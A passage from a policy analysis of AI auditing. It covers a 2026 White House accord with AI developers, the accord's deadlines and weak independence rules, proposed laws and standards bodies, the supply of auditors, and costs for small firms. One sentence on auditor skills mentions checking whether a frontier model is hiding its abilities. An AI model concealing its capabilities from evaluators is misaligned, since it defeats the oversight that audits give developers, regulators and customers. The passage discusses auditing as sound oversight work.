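2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

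Only the third layer is a third-party check. The directors on the committee serve the company, even if they are independent of its managers.

The accord created no new legal requirements. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that it had no enforcement mechanism. Basu (2026) describes it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as formalised self-regulation, with a vague reference to possible future laws. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it a start.

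The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
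| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet and review whether it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The last commitment is worded more weakly than the rest. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by that date.

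The deadlines are also in an awkward order. Companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need to have minimum standards for it to audit against. The board committees must review compliance by the day the standards are due, when few auditors are likely to have found anything. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai, whose company would benefit from stricter rules, criticizes these omissions. A developer could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that helped design its controls, asking it to examine a single model and letting it report in 2028.

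In January, customers will learn very little from the statement "we have hired an external auditor", because careful and careless developers can both truthfully make it. Customers should ask for the auditor's name, its other business with the developer, the scope of the audit and the date of the report.

### Proposals for stronger rules

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, is one of several proposals that would go further than the accord. It would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process, whereas the accord does not make access compulsory. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports the bill. Embedded evaluators could still become too friendly with the company.

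In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees US stockbrokers. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test models before release. Such a body could assign auditors and pay them from a common pool, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. The body's independence would depend on whether developers controlled its board and budget.

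Elon Musk wants developers, including Chinese ones, to test each other's models. Rivals have the expertise and no wish to flatter each other. But they might exaggerate faults to delay a competitor's release, or understate them in the hope of the same treatment.

In California, an earlier version of the bill SB 813 would have let developers volunteer for outside certification in return for some legal protection. It stalled in 2025, and Fathom, which backed it, planned a revised version, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). In June 2026, SB 813's sponsor and the legislator who wrote a second bill, AB 1405, announced that they were amending the two bills to work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). Legal protection would give developers a reason to take part, but it would also give them more reason to seek a lenient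 certifier, so a scheme that offers it should not let developers choose who certifies them.

The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act already specifies when developers of general-purpose models need an independent assessment, according to Tech Policy Press.

Brundage and colleagues also propose a non-profit body to audit the auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of US listed companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Gujarat's regulator already had the power to decertify auditors, but that power had little effect until someone regularly checked their work. A body for AI would therefore need a budget for such checks as well as the power to punish auditors.

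### Too few auditors, and the cost to small firms

A shortage of assessors was one reason the US suspended outside assessments of defence suppliers, and AI could face the same shortage. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understands. AI auditing is still fragmented and largely ad hoc, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025).

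The size of the AI assurance market is a poor guide to how many people could audit a leading developer. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts 524 companies in the UK market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024. But checking a hiring tool for bias requires different skills from judging whether a frontier model is hiding its abilities.

Auditing the leading developers might take only about 45 people working full-time. This assumes that each of the accord's six signatories has one in-depth audit a year, which takes ten experts three months, and releases six models a year, each of which takes ten experts a month to review. The audits would then take 18 months of work for a ten-person team and the reviews 36, or 54 in total. The defence programme, by contrast, had to find assessors for about 76,000 businesses. The difficulty for frontier AI is finding a few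 dozen people with the right skills who don't work for a developer or hope to soon.

Cost is a bigger problem for small companies. A $500,000 audit would take 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer earning $10 billion and 10% for a start-up earning $5 million. Desai warns that smaller firms could be priced out, and argues that requirements should match the risks.

Small companies do not necessarily need expensive audits. The plants in Gujarat had less than about $2 million in capital each, and auditors under the new system received about $900 per audit. That was affordable because the auditors took a short list of standard measurements. A small company that builds a scheduling assistant on another developer's model could have a similarly short audit, covering who can read customers' data, whether former employees still have access, and which version of the model it uses.
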